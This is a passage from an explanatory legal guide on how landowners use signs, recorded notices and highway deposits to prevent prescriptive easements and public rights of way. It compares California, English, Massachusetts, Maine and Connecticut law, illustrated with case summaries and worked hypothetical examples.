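*Miser* is not a precedent on section 1008, because the court did not certify the opinion for publication. Rule 8.1115(a) of the California Rules of Court bars courts and parties from citing or relying on such opinions, with limited exceptions. But the court took the rule on irrevocable licences from published cases that litigants can cite, including *Richardson v. Franc* (2015). An owner with correctly placed signs should therefore still object when a neighbour starts building a house that depends on the road.

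### An English sign that everybody ignored

In English law, long use of land can create a private easement only if the use is "without force", and use that continues despite the owner's clear objection does not qualify. *Winterburn v Bennett* established that a sign alone can be that objection. The law does not prescribe the sign's wording.

Trevor and Elizabeth Winterburn ran a fish and chip shop in Keighley, West Yorkshire, from 1987 or 1988, at the entrance to a Conservative Club's car park. Suppliers pulled into the car park up to nine times a week, and customers parked there while they bought their food. A sign on the wall at the entrance read "Private car park. For the use of Club patrons only", and the club had a similar one in its window. Anyone driving in could see the sign on the wall, but everyone connected with the shop ignored it. The club's steward told the Winterburns 12 to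 15 times over seven years that the land was the club's, and complained about customers getting in the way.

The wall sign stayed up until 2007. In 2010 Garry and Lynne Bennett bought the club and its car park, and in 2012 their tenant blocked the entrance to vehicles. The Winterburns claimed they had gained rights over the car park through more than twenty years' use.

The Winterburns won at the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes about land registration. Estates Gazette's *Bennett and another v Winterburn and another* gives the tribunal's reasons. The signs were older than the Winterburns' business and did not address them in particular, and the club knew that drivers were ignoring the signs but had not sent a solicitor's letter or gone to court. In 2015 Judge Purle, in the Upper Tribunal, reversed the decision on parking, and the Winterburns appealed.

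Their barrister, Jonathan Gaunt QC, accepted that a sign would be enough if an owner could do nothing more. But he argued that an owner who knows that people are ignoring a sign must take whatever further steps are practicable. The club could have put a chain across the entrance, objected in person, written letters or threatened to sue. He suggested that a stiff letter every year would have been enough. In oral argument he went further and said that an owner whose protest fails should make stronger ones, and finally sue if necessary.

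The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2016. David Richards LJ agreed that the owner's objection had to be continuing and in proportion to the use, but he held that signs which were clearly visible all the time met both conditions. It made no difference that they were there before the shopkeepers arrived. He also reasoned that most people do not want a confrontation with their neighbours, some are afraid of one, and most cannot afford to sue. "There is a social cost to confrontation", he wrote, and property law should not require it unless absolutely necessary.

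The Winterburns' side has some merit. If the club watched people ignore its sign for twenty years and did little about it, a shopkeeper might reasonably conclude that the club did not mind. But a shopkeeper who knows about the sign can ask the club whether it still applies, and asking costs him less than sending solicitors' letters every year would cost the club.

The ruling also rejected a stricter test that still appears in legal guides. In *Smith v Brudenell-Bruce*, Pumfrey J had suggested that use is contentious when the owner is doing everything to contest it that is consistent with his means and proportionate to the use. Property Law UK's *To What Extent Can a Prescriptive Easement Claim Be Scuppered by Signage* quotes that test alongside *Winterburn*, but the Court of Appeal held that earlier cases do not require an owner to do so much. A sign can still lose its effect if it becomes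 redundant. Estates Gazette reports that Judge Purle made this exception, though nobody suggested that it applied to the club's sign. An example might be a sign left up years after a club had closed.

The Winterburns did keep a right for people to walk across the car park. The signs did not prevent this right because they dealt only with parking, according to the government's summary of the 2015 decision, *(1) Garry Bennett (2) Lynne Marie Bennett v (1) Trevor Anthony Winterburn* (2016). The Bennetts had argued that trespassing customers could not earn a right for the shop, since the club could not have sued the Winterburns for what their customers did. Judge Purle held that the benefit to the shop's land was enough. The later appeal did not concern walking. A sign that also forbade entry on foot would probably have protected the owners against both claims.

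### What the words cover

Two decisions about six weeks apart in 2024 show how much a few words can matter.

*Adam Thomas Nicholson & Anor v Ian Reginald Hale & Anor* (Upper Tribunal, 2024) concerned a short cut used by Ian and Jacqueline Hale, solicitors with an office in a Nottingham terrace. For more than twenty years from December 1996, they and their visitors climbed a metal staircase on the forecourt of a house two doors away. A sign high on the wall beside the staircase, measuring 20 cm by 6 cm, read "This staircase and forecourt is private property" and, below that, "No public right of way". New owners bought the house in 2020 and removed the staircase that November.

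The first judge found that anyone going up the staircase could read the sign, but thought it ruled out only a public right of way and that the Hales had gained a private one. Edwin Johnson J reversed her decision, holding that people read signs with common sense and do not draw legal distinctions of that kind. A reasonable person would take "private property" to mean that nobody could use the staircase without the owner's authority, and the line about the public reinforced that message.

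The Hales said they could not remember seeing the sign, and no witness recalled reading it. Their claim still failed, because the test was whether a reasonable user would have seen and read the sign.

In *Sagier v Kaur*, by contrast, signs failed to prevent a right of way. The case concerned a private road in a Smethwick housing development completed in 1999. Estates Gazette's *Appellant succeeds in establishing right of way* describes the road as a succession of driveways that neighbours had to cross to reach the public highway. Mr Sagier claimed a right of way based on use since 1999. Mrs Kaur relied on signs reading "No Public Right of Way", which, according to CMS's *Give Me A Sign!*, stood there from 2000 and for some years afterwards. The Upper Tribunal overruled the First-tier Tribunal and held that the signs had not made walking along the road contentious.

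According to Property Law UK, the judge, Martin Rodger KC, reasoned that a neighbour who read the sign in that setting would have understood it to refer to members of the public and not to people living on the road. He added that an ambiguous sign would not have been enough either.

The Hales were neighbours too, so being a neighbour cannot by itself explain the different results. The Nottingham sign included the words "private property", which the Smethwick signs lacked. The layout probably mattered as well, because on a road where residents crossed one another's driveways every day, a sign about the public made sense as a notice to outsiders. A sign reading "Private road, no public right of way" on such a road could still lead to a dispute.

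English judges have considered several other wordings, some of them in cases about village greens, where the same principles apply.

| Wording | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Private car park. For the use of Club patrons only" | Car park, Keighley | Stopped a parking right, but not a right to walk |
| "This staircase and forecourt is private property", "No public right of way" | Forecourt, Nottingham | Stopped a neighbour's right of way |
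| "No Public Right of Way" | Shared private road, Smethwick | Did not stop a neighbour's right of way on foot |
| "No Public Right of Way" | Beside paths on Warneford Meadow, Oxfordshire | Did not make recreation on the meadow contentious |
| "It is dangerous to trespass on the golf course" | Golf course, Redcar | Did not make recreation contentious |
| "Private Property" and "Access prohibited" without the council's express consent | Trap Grounds, Oxford | Made recreation contentious |

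The notices on Warneford Meadow stood beside paths, so Judge Waksman read them as applying only to the paths. The golf club at Redcar warned people of a danger but didn't ask them to keep out. Sullivan J pointed out that the club could easily have written "Private property. Keep out".

Judge Waksman also set out general principles, which Edwin Johnson J applied in Nottingham. What the owner privately meant by a notice is usually irrelevant. If the notice is ambiguous, a court will ask why the owner did not put up a clearer one. Judge Waksman doubted that lack of money would excuse an owner for giving users too little warning.

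### When people tear the signs down

People who arrive after someone has removed a sign don't see its warning. The Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Taylor v Betterment Properties (Weymouth) Ltd* (2012), which concerned 46 acres of former grazing land in Dorset, crossed by two public footpaths. The county council registered the land as a village green in June 2001, on evidence that local people had used it since 1977. A later owner applied to remove it from the register.

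Until about 1984 the Curtis family, which then owned the land, repeatedly put up signs stating that it was private or that people should keep out. Some local people kept vandalising or removing them, so others who walked there never saw one. The Open Spaces Society's *The Betterment Case* (2018) sets out how the court judged each of the family's precautions. The boundary fences made no difference, because many people came in along the public footpaths. The family and its employees had challenged some trespassers, but too rarely to make the use contentious. The land came off the register because of the signs.

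Patten LJ held that an owner does not have to do the impossible. If most peaceable users never see a sign, a court must ask whether the owner put up too few signs or put them in the wrong place. But if vandals remove signs that would otherwise have been adequate, the owner has done all that the law requires, even towards people who never saw them. The use was therefore contentious until at least 1984, and the 17 years between then and the registration were not enough.

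This is hard on honest walkers, who lose because strangers damaged the signs. Patten LJ answered that nobody can acquire rights over property by unlawful means, and that a claimant should not benefit from the damage by calling only witnesses who missed the signs because of it. His ruling also fits Fry J's account of prescription, which depends on what the owner tolerated, since an owner who keeps replacing signs is plainly not tolerating the use.

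The UK Supreme Court decided a further appeal in *Taylor v Betterment Properties (Weymouth) Ltd* (2014). In 2016, the Court of Appeal was still relying on the 2012 ruling about signs.

How long an owner must keep replacing defaced signs is unclear. At Redcar, somebody painted out the golf club's notices on the night they went up. The club repainted and replaced them three times, then gave up. Sullivan J held that no owner could reasonably have thought that this made its objection clear. But he relied partly on the notices' ambiguous wording, so the decision does not show that three attempts are too few.

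### Signs on English public paths

In England and Wales, an owner who wants to prevent a path from becoming public can put up a notice that is "inconsistent with the dedication of the way as a highway", under section 31(3) of the Highways Act 1980. If people using the path can see the notice and the owner maintains it, it is sufficient evidence that the owner did not intend to dedicate the path, unless someone proves that the owner did intend to. Section 31(4) lets a landlord put up such a notice even while a tenant is in possession of the land.

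A sign reading "No public right of way" failed against a neighbour in Smethwick, but it works well here because it directly contradicts dedication. Judge Waksman called it a classic response to an application for new public footpaths. Section 31(3) does not require the owner to forbid walking. A notice saying that people may use the path only with the owner's permission also seems inconsistent with dedication, so an owner who welcomes walkers can still protect the land.

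If someone tears down or defaces the sign, section 31(5) allows the owner to notify the council that the path is not dedicated as a highway, instead of repeatedly replacing the sign. Like the sign, this notice is sufficient evidence unless somebody proves otherwise. It generally goes to the county, metropolitan district or London borough council for the place where the path lies. Subsection (5) applies only where the owner has already put up a sign under subsection (3). An owner who has never had one needs the separate procedure in section 31(6), which involves depositing a map and declarations.

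Subsection (5) does not state how long the notice to the council remains effective. A cautious owner would also put the sign back, particularly if neighbours use the path, because the notice concerns only public rights.

**Example – one track with two kinds of user**

From June 2022, a neighbour drives along a farm track in England and villagers walk along it. In May 2030 the owner puts up a sign at each end reading "No public right of way".

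The signs show that the owner does not intend to dedicate the track to the public. They may not affect the neighbour, who could argue from *Sagier* that the signs were meant for strangers. If she is correct, she will have a right of way at the end of May 2042. Signs reading "Private property. No entry on foot or by vehicle without the owner's permission" would have stopped both her and the villagers from acquiring a right.

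In 2031 somebody steals both signs. The owner writes to the council, and the letter protects the land against a claim by the public. To stop the neighbour from gaining a right, the owner has to replace the signs with better ones or write to her directly.

### How to judge a sign

An owner can test an existing or planned sign by asking six questions.

- Who put it up? In California it must be the owner or an authorised agent. For an English public path, section 31 defines the owner as the person entitled to dispose of the freehold, so a tenant farmer should not assume that their own sign counts.
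- Where is it? California's rules on entrances and spacing are exact. In England the number of signs depends on the size and layout of the land. One was enough for a small forecourt in Nottingham, but 46 acres in Dorset needed several. Richman also advises checking local rules on where an owner may place signs.
- Which uses does the wording cover? An English sign should deal with walking, driving and parking if all three are happening. In California the owner should copy the statutory sentence exactly.
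- Who will read it? Neighbours may think that a sign about "the public" has nothing to do with them.
- Is it still there, and can people still read it? Section 1008 does not set a length of time for posting, unlike the statutes in some other states that require six days, so a California owner should keep the signs up permanently. Somebody should inspect them regularly and replace any that are missing or illegible.
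- Can the owner prove all this decades later? Nobody in the Nottingham case knew when the sign first went up, and the earliest evidence was a photograph from July 2000. If the earliest photograph had dated from 2017, the Hales could have shown twenty years' use before it. The photographs were also too distant to read the wording, and the owners could not take better ones from the staircase because they had demolished it. The owner should take dated photographs from where a user would stand, close enough to read the words, and take new ones at each inspection.

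## Recording or serving a notice under American statutes

A sign needs upkeep, and the owner may have to prove decades later that it was there. Several American states let owners use a written notice instead. An owner records the notice by filing it in a public office where anyone can look it up, or serves it by delivering it to a particular person in the way the law requires. Owners in California use the notice to give permission, while those in Massachusetts, Maine and Connecticut use it to tell users that they oppose what the users are doing.

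### Recording permission in California

Under section 813 of the California Civil Code, the owner shown in the public land records can record a notice with the recorder of any county that contains part of the land. The notice describes the land and states that any use of it by the public or any person "is by permission, and subject to control, of owner". The wording only has to be substantially the same as the statute's.

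The notice does not affect uses that a written agreement, deed, map or dedication already allows, so an owner cannot use it to turn a neighbour's written right of way into a permission the owner can withdraw.

Once the owner records the notice, it is "conclusive evidence" that people who use the land from then on have the owner's consent. A claimant can normally contest evidence of permission, for example by testifying that the owner never agreed to her crossing or that she told him she didn't need his permission. After a notice is recorded, that testimony wouldn't help her, because the court must find that she had permission and reject her claim to a prescriptive easement.

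The same rule protects the owner against a claim that the land has become public. In *Scher v. Burke*, the Supreme Court of California explained that the law can imply an offer to dedicate land if the public has used it openly, continuously and adversely for longer than the prescriptive period. People who cross under a recorded notice have permission, so their use is not adverse and does not count toward that claim.

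In return, the owner may not prevent appropriate public use "by physical obstruction, notice or otherwise" until he revokes the notice. He can set reasonable restrictions on the time, place and manner of use, such as opening a path only in daylight and to people on foot. Use that ignores these restrictions does not count as public use towards implied dedication. An owner who wants to lock the gate against everyone must first record a revocation in the same office. After that, use of the land is no longer conclusively permissive, so he should close the way promptly or make his objection clear.

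Few walkers search the county records before crossing a field, so the notice can defeat claims by people who never heard of it. Letting them keep walking in the meantime makes this only a little fairer, because the owner can revoke the notice whenever he likes.

### When the owner also has to write to the user

If somebody other than the general public is using the land, such as a neighbour who drives across the owner's yard, a notice recorded under section 813 is effective only if the owner also serves it on that user by registered mail.

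Section 1009 of California's Civil Code prevents most recreational use by the public from becoming a permanent right, so neighbours are now usually the greater risk to landowners. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Pulido v. Pereira* (2015) shows how little the section helps against a neighbour.

Alfred Pereira bought land in Calaveras County in 2006 and the next year blocked Quartz Hill Drive, which his neighbours used to reach their properties. One family, the Pulidos, had driven along it once or twice a month since 2001 to walk around their land and shoot at targets. A previous owner of Pereira's land had strung a cable across the entrance to stop young people holding parties and others dumping rubbish there, but he never locked it. Pereira argued that the Pulidos were using the road for recreation, so section 1009 barred their claim. The court held that the section did not apply, because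 they wanted a private right to reach their own property. They kept the right to use the road, and the trial judge awarded them $1 in damages.

A previous owner who did not mind the neighbours using the road could have recorded a notice under section 813 and sent it to each of them by registered mail before any had used the road for five years. They could then have kept using it without gaining an easement by prescription.

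Section 813 does not state whether the owner must write again when a neighbour sells. A cautious owner would send the buyer a registered letter too, because in the English case *London Tara* the permission ended when the hotel next door changed hands.

### Recording compared with posting in California

A section 1008 sign works against both neighbours and strangers, even if the owner doesn't know who they are. The recorded notice also covers the public, but it works against a neighbour only if the owner can write to her. A sign is therefore the better first step for an owner who has found tyre marks and doesn't know whose they are.

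A recorded notice is easier to prove, because the recorder's copy shows its date and wording, and a postal receipt can show when the owner sent the notice. It can also outlast the owner who made it, as the 1967 affidavit in *Miser* did.

A sign may fall down, or the owner may overlook an entrance, while a recorded notice is most likely to fail because nobody sent the letter. Both also fail if the wrong person posts the sign or records the notice. Texaco's sign failed for that reason in *Aaron v. Dunham*, and Texaco could not have recorded a valid notice either.

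An owner who posts signs is freer to close the land, because section 1008 does not require him to keep it open to the public while the signs are up.

### Announcing opposition in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, an owner can stop a use from becoming a right without permitting it. Under section 3 of chapter 187 of the state's laws, titled *Notice of intention to prevent acquisition by custom*, an owner who fears that somebody may gain an easement over the land can give notice that he intends to prevent it.

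The owner can post a copy of the notice in a conspicuous place on the land for six successive days. That prevents anyone from acquiring the easement "by use for any length of time thereafter". Or the owner can have a copy served on a particular person, in the same way as a summons in a lawsuit. That prevents that person from acquiring the easement. The owner's agent, guardian or conservator can also give the notice.

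The owner can take the notice down after the six days. The statute does not require anyone to read it, and a neighbour who was on holiday that week may never learn that her use has stopped counting. English courts ask whether a reasonable user would have seen and read a sign, which protects users more. If the owner knows who the user is, serving her directly is fairer and leaves less to argue about.

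A Massachusetts owner can prove the posting or service by having an officer who is qualified to serve legal papers certify it. The officer writes the certificate on the original notice, and the owner records the two together at the registry of deeds within three months. The certificate is then "conclusive evidence" that the officer posted or served the notice. California uses the same phrase, but there the notice is conclusive evidence that later use was by permission. A Massachusetts owner who forgets to record the certificate still has the protection of the notice, but will need other proof that it was posted or served.

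The notice can prevent only a right that is not yet complete. *Prescriptive Easement* (2022), a model instruction for Massachusetts juries, states in a footnote that an owner may "terminate the easement" by posting or serving a notice. That wording is too broad if it means an owner can cancel a right after the twenty years have passed. Section 3 is about preventing somebody from acquiring an easement, and the next section allows for a recipient who already has one.

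### Why the notice makes the user act

Before the notice, the neighbour has no reason to go to court, because each year of silence from the owner strengthens her claim.

Section 4 (*Effect of notice*) in the Massachusetts General Laws changes this by treating the notice as a "disturbance" of the easement, meaning an interference for which the easement's holder can sue. The neighbour can therefore ask a court to decide at once whether she has the right, even if the owner has not blocked the way. If she wins, she recovers her full costs, even if the court awards only nominal damages.

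Her response should depend on how long she has been driving there. If it is twelve years, she has no right to prove, and further driving will not create one. If it is twenty-one, the notice does not take away her right, but it gives her a reason to prove it while people still remember when she started. The owner can wait in either case. The law has moved the burden of acting from the owner, who would otherwise lose by staying silent, to the person claiming a right.

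That seems reasonable, because the neighbour is usually better placed to prove when her own use began. It is worse for somebody with a valid easement, who may have to bring a lawsuit because of a notice that was posted for six days. The rule on costs is meant to compensate her, but section 4 does not mention lawyers' fees. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own, so she could win and still have to pay her lawyer.

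### Maine's version and its mirror rule

Section 812 of title 14 of the Maine Revised Statutes, *Acquisition of rights-of-way and easements by adverse possession; notice to prevent*, provides for a similar notice. An owner can post it for six successive days or have an officer serve it on particular people. An officer's certificate is again conclusive if the owner records it within three months. The section expressly covers claims by the public as well as by individuals.

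Maine also makes an exception for land in its unorganized territory, the large, thinly populated part of the state that has no town government. Owners there can record the notice at the registry of deeds instead of posting it. This saves owners of remote woodland a trip to post a notice that perhaps nobody would pass in six days, but it also makes the people using the land less likely to learn of the notice.

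The Maine Superior Court's *Clement v. Shea* shows how the notice affects the years a claimant can count. In the mid-1950s Arno Shea let his relatives and neighbours build a road across his land to reach their plots near Green Lake in Ellsworth, provided they maintained it. He later refused requests for a written right of way. As traffic increased and people began ploughing the road in winter without asking him, he had a section 812 notice posted at six places along it in November 1995. In 1999 he put up a sign saying he would close the road, and his neighbours sued.

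The court held that the November 1995 notice had fixed the neighbours' rights at that date, so they needed twenty years of qualifying use before it. Richard and Delia Gray, for example, had bought their plot in 1977. By 1999 they had owned it for about 22 years, but only about 18 of those came before the notice. To reach twenty, they had to add years from the previous owner, who had worked on the road and so had probably used it on Shea's terms.

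The neighbours would have lost even without the notice, because the court found that Shea had permitted their use all along. The notice gave the court one definite date to count back from for all the plots. Shea had died before the 2003 trial, so a dated certificate was more useful to his family than an argument about what he had told people.

Maine also protects people who already have an easement. If a landowner fences across a neighbour's right of way and the fence stays there for twenty years, the neighbour can lose the right. Under the Maine Revised Statutes' *Adverse obstruction on rights-of-way; interruption by notice*, the neighbour can prevent this, without removing the fence, by serving and recording a written notice that she intends to contest the loss. (This section is also numbered 813, but it is unrelated to California's.) Under the two Maine sections, both landowners and people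 who use a path can lose rights by doing nothing for twenty years, and either can prevent this with a notice.

### Why "no trespassing" signs failed in Connecticut

In Connecticut, a person can acquire an easement through fifteen years of use. Under sections 47-38 to 47-40 of the Connecticut General Statutes, the owner can stop this by giving written notice to the person who claims or uses the way. The notice must state that the owner disputes the right and intends to prevent it.

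In Connecticut, an officer must serve the notice like a summons on the user, or on the user's agent or guardian, and posting it on the landowner's own land is not enough. If none of these people is in the state, the officer serves whoever occupies the land that the easement would benefit, or attaches the notice to the house there if nobody does. If the landowner cannot find out who owns the land that would benefit, he can have a copy posted on it and serve the person last assessed for tax on it. The notice works only if the landowner then records it and the proof of service in the town's land records within three months, whereas in Massachusetts recording only helps to prove the notice.

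As in Massachusetts, the notice is a disturbance that lets the claimant sue at once and recover full costs if she wins.

The Connecticut Supreme Court's decision in *Frech v. Piontkowski* (2010) shows what can happen to owners who object in other ways. The defendants owned a reservoir in Old Saybrook. Families whose houses backed onto it had boated, swum, fished and skated there for more than 25 years, and one family had trucked in sand to make a beach.

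The owners had put "No Trespassing" signs in the water, but the families removed them. The owners also ejected one family's son twice, and one of the owners' sons testified that he asked people to leave when he saw them. The owners sent a letter too, but it objected to a satellite dish, not the boating. The trial court found that none of this had interrupted the use. The Supreme Court upheld the finding, noting that nothing the owners had done met the requirements of section 47-38. The families kept the right to use the whole reservoir.

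In *Frech*, removing the signs helped the claimants because it suggested that they did not recognise the owners' right to keep them out. An English court following *Winterburn* on visible signs and *Taylor* on signs that people tear down would probably have decided the case differently.

The Connecticut result is hard on owners who faced the confrontation that English judges wanted to spare people. They did more than the Keighley club did and still lost. In the rule's favour, a served and recorded notice makes clear when the owner objected and to what, and a later buyer can find it. The decision is also limited, because the Supreme Court considered only whether the evidence supported the trial court's finding and expressly left open whether a statutory notice is the only way to interrupt a use.

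Notes in Connecticut's official code record a similar result in an earlier case, where 28 years' use in disregard of a no trespassing sign created a right of way. They also record that a boundary agreement did not count as a notice under section 47-38. A Connecticut owner who relies on a sign, or on a document written for another purpose, takes a considerable risk.

Some owners also give notice too late. In *Zavisza v. Hastings* (1955), the owners gave a statutory notice in May 1952, but the trial court found that the neighbour and previous owners of his land had used the road for about a hundred years. On that finding, the fifteen years of use needed to establish a right had ended in the nineteenth century.

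### The four notices side by side

| State | Wording | Delivery | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Use is by the owner's permission | Recording, plus registered mail to any user who is not simply a member of the public | Until the owner records a revocation | Later use is conclusively permissive |
| Massachusetts | Owner intends to prevent an easement | Posting for six successive days, or service on particular people | No end date in the statute | Later use cannot create the easement, and the claimant can sue at once |
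| Maine | Owner intends to prevent an easement | Posting for six successive days, service on particular people, or recording for land in the unorganized territory | No end date in the statute | Later use cannot create the easement |
| Connecticut | Owner disputes the easement and intends to prevent it | Service on the user, and recording within three months | No end date in the statute | Use counts as interrupted, and the claimant can sue at once |

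**Example – three notices that come to nothing**

A neighbour starts driving across a field on 1 June 2022.

In California, the owner records a section 813 notice in 2026 but does not send it to her. She completes five years of use at the end of May 2027 and gains an easement.

In Connecticut, an officer serves the notice on a woman in early May 2037, a few weeks before she completes fifteen years of using the owner's land. The owner doesn't record the notice until October, more than three months after service, and so has not met the conditions for interrupting her use.

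In Massachusetts, the owner posts a notice on 28 May 2042. The twenty years of use end on 31 May, when the notice has been up for only four days. The person using the land can argue that her right was complete before the notice had been up for the required time.

### A notice that did not stop an occupier

The New England notices are about easements, so an owner who uses such a notice against somebody occupying the land may still lose the land. In *Rothery v. MacDonald* (1952), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered a strip about 300 feet long and 25 feet wide beside the beach at Scituate Harbor. Both sides' deeds appeared to include the strip, and the trial judge could not work out where the old boundary lay.

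Four small houses stood on the strip. The Rothery side had rented out three of them every summer since 1924. In about 1938 MacDonald moved the fourth onto the strip and used it as a camp and to store moss. In 1940 he posted a "notice to prevent easements" under section 3.

The Rothery side needed twenty years of possession. If the notice had interrupted it, they would have had only about 16 years, counting from 1924. The court held that the notice did not necessarily interrupt their possession. The statute and the notice dealt only with easements, while the Rothery side were claiming ownership. Posting the notice was an act of ownership that a judge could take into account, but the notice might have occupied only a tiny part of the land while they continued to possess the rest. The trial judge had even thought that staying on after the notice made their possession "all the more open and defiant".

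MacDonald's notice saved him no land, but he kept the land under his shack and half the distance to the house on either side, because building there had interrupted the other party's possession of that part.

In 1996, Connecticut created a notice for owners to use against occupiers. *Adverse Possession* (Coppolo, 2006), a report by the state legislature's research office, explains that an owner can interrupt the fifteen years needed for ownership by serving the notice on the occupier and recording it. The owner also has to enter the land to assert his claim, and sue within a year of recording the notice. Connecticut's notice against an easement doesn't require the owner to sue, so he can leave that to the user.

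## Depositing English highway declarations and registering light obstruction notices

English owners can also protect land by putting a document on an official register. A highway deposit protects against new public paths, a landowner statement against a new village green, and a light obstruction notice against a neighbour's right to light.

### The map, the statement and the declaration

Highway deposits come under section 31(6) of the Highways Act 1980, which applies in England and Wales. The owner first gives the council a map of the land and a statement of which ways across it, if any, he accepts as public highways. A farmer with one public footpath would mark it on the map and admit no others. Leaving the footpath off would not end the public's right to use it, because the council's definitive map is conclusive evidence of the highways it shows.

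An owner who has made a deposit still needs to lodge a later declaration that he has dedicated no other way since the deposit. Under *Dedication of way as highway presumed after public use for 20 years*, this declaration is sufficient evidence, unless someone proves the contrary, that he did not intend to dedicate one during that time. The next declaration covers the time since the previous one, and a buyer or heir can lodge it.

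In England the owner has 20 years from the deposit to lodge the first declaration, and 20 years from each declaration to lodge the next. In Wales the interval is 10 years, and the owner must make a statutory declaration, which is more formal than the signed statement of truth that England now accepts.

England also had a 10-year interval until 1 October 2013, and the change did not extend older deposits. The environment department, Defra, first advised councils that it did, then corrected the mistake, according to the version history in its *Guidance to Commons Registration Authorities in England on Sections 15A to 15C* (2016). North Yorkshire County Council's *S31 Guidance Notes and Fees* (2022) likewise gives older submissions only 10 years. An English owner who made a deposit in September 2013 had until September 2023 to lodge a declaration, while one who waited another month has until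 October 2033. Anyone buying land with an old deposit therefore has reason to check its date.

Defra also believes that the owner must make the first declaration separately, after the deposit. Its guidance does not bind the courts, but the wording of the Act supports this view. The declaration covers the time since the deposit, so if the owner submits both on the same day, the declaration covers no time.

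This mistake is easy to make because the official form, CA16, has parts for both documents. According to Defra, an owner can use one form for both only if the two documents concern different land. Staffordshire County Council's *Landowner and Highways Statements and Declarations* repeats Defra's view but also lists a single fee for a statement and declaration together. An owner who pays that fee should ask the council to confirm that the declaration will have a later date than the deposit.

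### Why a deposit counts although no walker sees it

Councils used to put up notices on the land when they received a highway deposit, but since December 2016 they have not had to. Someone who crosses the land every morning will learn of the deposit only by checking the council's register. Normally an owner cannot rely on intentions he has kept from the people using a path, as the House of Lords held in *R (on the application of Godmanchester Town Council) v. Secretary of State* (2007).

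The case concerned two paths. One went round Monk's Pit, a flooded gravel pit in Godmanchester owned by the Church Commissioners. During the relevant 20 years, the Commissioners had written to the planning authority to complain that people were walking where there was no public footpath. The other path crossed the Yattendon Estate in Berkshire, where a farm tenancy required the tenant to keep trespassers off and not to allow any footpath to arise. Planning inspectors accepted the letter and the tenancy clause as evidence that the owners had not intended to dedicate the paths, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

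The House of Lords reversed those decisions because people using the paths would not have learned of either document. Lord Hoffmann held that an owner's "intention" in section 31 means what a reasonable user of the path would have understood the owner to intend, not what the owner privately thought.

His main reason was that owners hardly ever mean to give a path to the public. When people walk somewhere for decades, it is usually because the owner is tolerant, good-natured, unaware of them or slow to act. If private intention mattered, almost every owner could truthfully deny having meant to dedicate a path, and the presumption of dedication after 20 years' use would be useless. A well-advised owner could also sign a declaration, lock it in a safe and close the path a few years later. The 20 years before the closure would then include the declaration, which would defeat the walkers' claim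 even though they had no way of knowing about it.

The Court of Appeal had reasoned the other way, partly because of the official notices. If somebody tears down an owner's sign, the owner can protect himself by writing to the council, but walkers are unlikely to see that letter. The court therefore concluded that Parliament could not have meant owners to tell walkers in general what they intended. Lord Hoffmann replied that Parliament allowed notice to the council as a second best, much as a court may allow another way of delivering legal papers when the usual one is impractical. Walkers may not visit the council's offices, but organisations such as the Ramblers' Association know where to look. Lord Hope described the council as, in effect, the guardian of the public interest. He added that the elaborate procedure for maps and declarations would be pointless if a letter to the owner's solicitor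 had the same effect.

Lord Hope's reading of the statute is hard to dispute. But the argument that the Ramblers will find the deposit is less comforting to a villager who has walked the path for nineteen years and knows nobody in the Ramblers. Under the law, she depends on somebody else to read the register for her. Still, a deposit is easier for her to discover than a letter in a safe, because the register is public and free to inspect. Suffolk County Council's *Landowner deposits under section 31(6) of the Highways Act 1980* describes an online version with scanned copies of the documents. She can also keep walking, because a deposit does not close the path.

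### How the dates work out

**Example – a path that villagers have used since 2010**

In June 2010, people start walking across a field in England every day, openly and without permission. The owner puts up no signs and challenges nobody. The table lists four things he might do and assumes that the walkers continue throughout.

| What the owner does | Which years the walkers can count | Result |
|---|---|---|
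| Makes a deposit in June 2027 and a declaration in May 2047 | 17 before the deposit, then a new count from May 2047 | No public path, and the next declaration is due by May 2067 |
| Makes a deposit in June 2027 and a declaration in June 2028 | 17 before the deposit, then a new count from June 2028 | No public path, and the next declaration is due by June 2048 |
| Makes a deposit in June 2027 but never a declaration | At best for the owner, a new count from June 2027 | The walkers have 20 years by June 2047 |
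| Makes a deposit in June 2031 | All 20 from June 2011 to June 2031 | The path is already public unless he has other evidence |

A declaration in June 2028 covers only the twelve months since the deposit, but that is enough because the owner does not have to show a lack of intention for the whole 20 years. Counsel for the walkers argued in *Godmanchester* that he did, and Lord Hoffmann rejected the argument. If the owner's evidence covers part of the period and leaves the walkers with fewer than 20 years, the claim fails. In this example, the walkers could not complete 20 years of use that excludes those twelve months until June 2048.

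Declaring early is therefore safer than waiting until the deadline. An owner who plans to declare in 2047 may have died, sold the land or forgotten by then, and Suffolk does not send reminders. A claim could also arrive in 2035, when he has made a deposit but no declaration. He could try to lodge a declaration then, since section 31(6) allows one at any time within the 20 years, but the walkers would probably object that he had waited until the dispute began. He can avoid that argument by sending one more form early, and Suffolk charges less to process it if he sends it within a year of an unchanged deposit.

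### If the owner misses the declaration

If an owner makes a deposit in June 2027 and then does nothing, the owner's position depends partly on whether the deposit itself brings the public's right into question, which the House of Lords did not have to decide. The 20 years for a public path are counted back from the date when someone brings that right into question. If the deposit did so, the walkers had only 17 years in June 2027 and could not rely on them.

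Lord Hoffmann thought a deposit or declaration would probably bring the right into question, because its purpose is to tell the public that the owner does not accept a right of way. Lord Hope treated it as doing so. Suffolk goes further, telling owners that a valid deposit stops time running and is an effective challenge to future claims.

Even on that view, the deposit protects the owner for only 20 years, because the walkers can start counting again the day after he makes it. If he locks the gate in 2048, they can count back to 2028, and he has no declaration for any of those years. Lodging one in 2048 would be too late, because he had to do so within 20 years of the deposit.

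If a deposit does not bring the right into question, the owner is worse off. The walkers could count back from any challenge from June 2030 onwards, including years before the deposit. Without a declaration, he would have no statutory evidence against them. An owner who realises in 2040 that he forgot to declare should do so at once, since he still has seven years.

Under the statute, a declaration is evidence about the years since the last document. In the example, a declaration in May 2047 covers the two decades before it, and the owner will need another one to cover the two decades after. Staffordshire's web page makes a declaration sound as if it protects future years, because it describes one as "valid" for 20 years, after which it expires and the public must use the route for a full 20 years to make a claim.

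### Why a deposit in 2031 is too late

By June 2030 the villagers have walked across the field for 20 years. A deposit in June 2031 lets them count back 20 years from that date, and they have used the path throughout that period. The owner's later declarations cannot help with those years, because the first covers only the time since June 2031. Lord Hope warned of this in *Godmanchester*.

The owner of Bossington House in Hampshire also objected too late, though in a different way. Villagers had used a footpath across the land since 1885, and in 1931 a new owner began turning back people who did not live nearby. In *Fairey v Southampton County Council* (1956), the Court of Appeal accepted that this had brought the public's right to use the path into question. But the villagers' use over the previous 20 years, from 1911 to 1931, had already made the path public.

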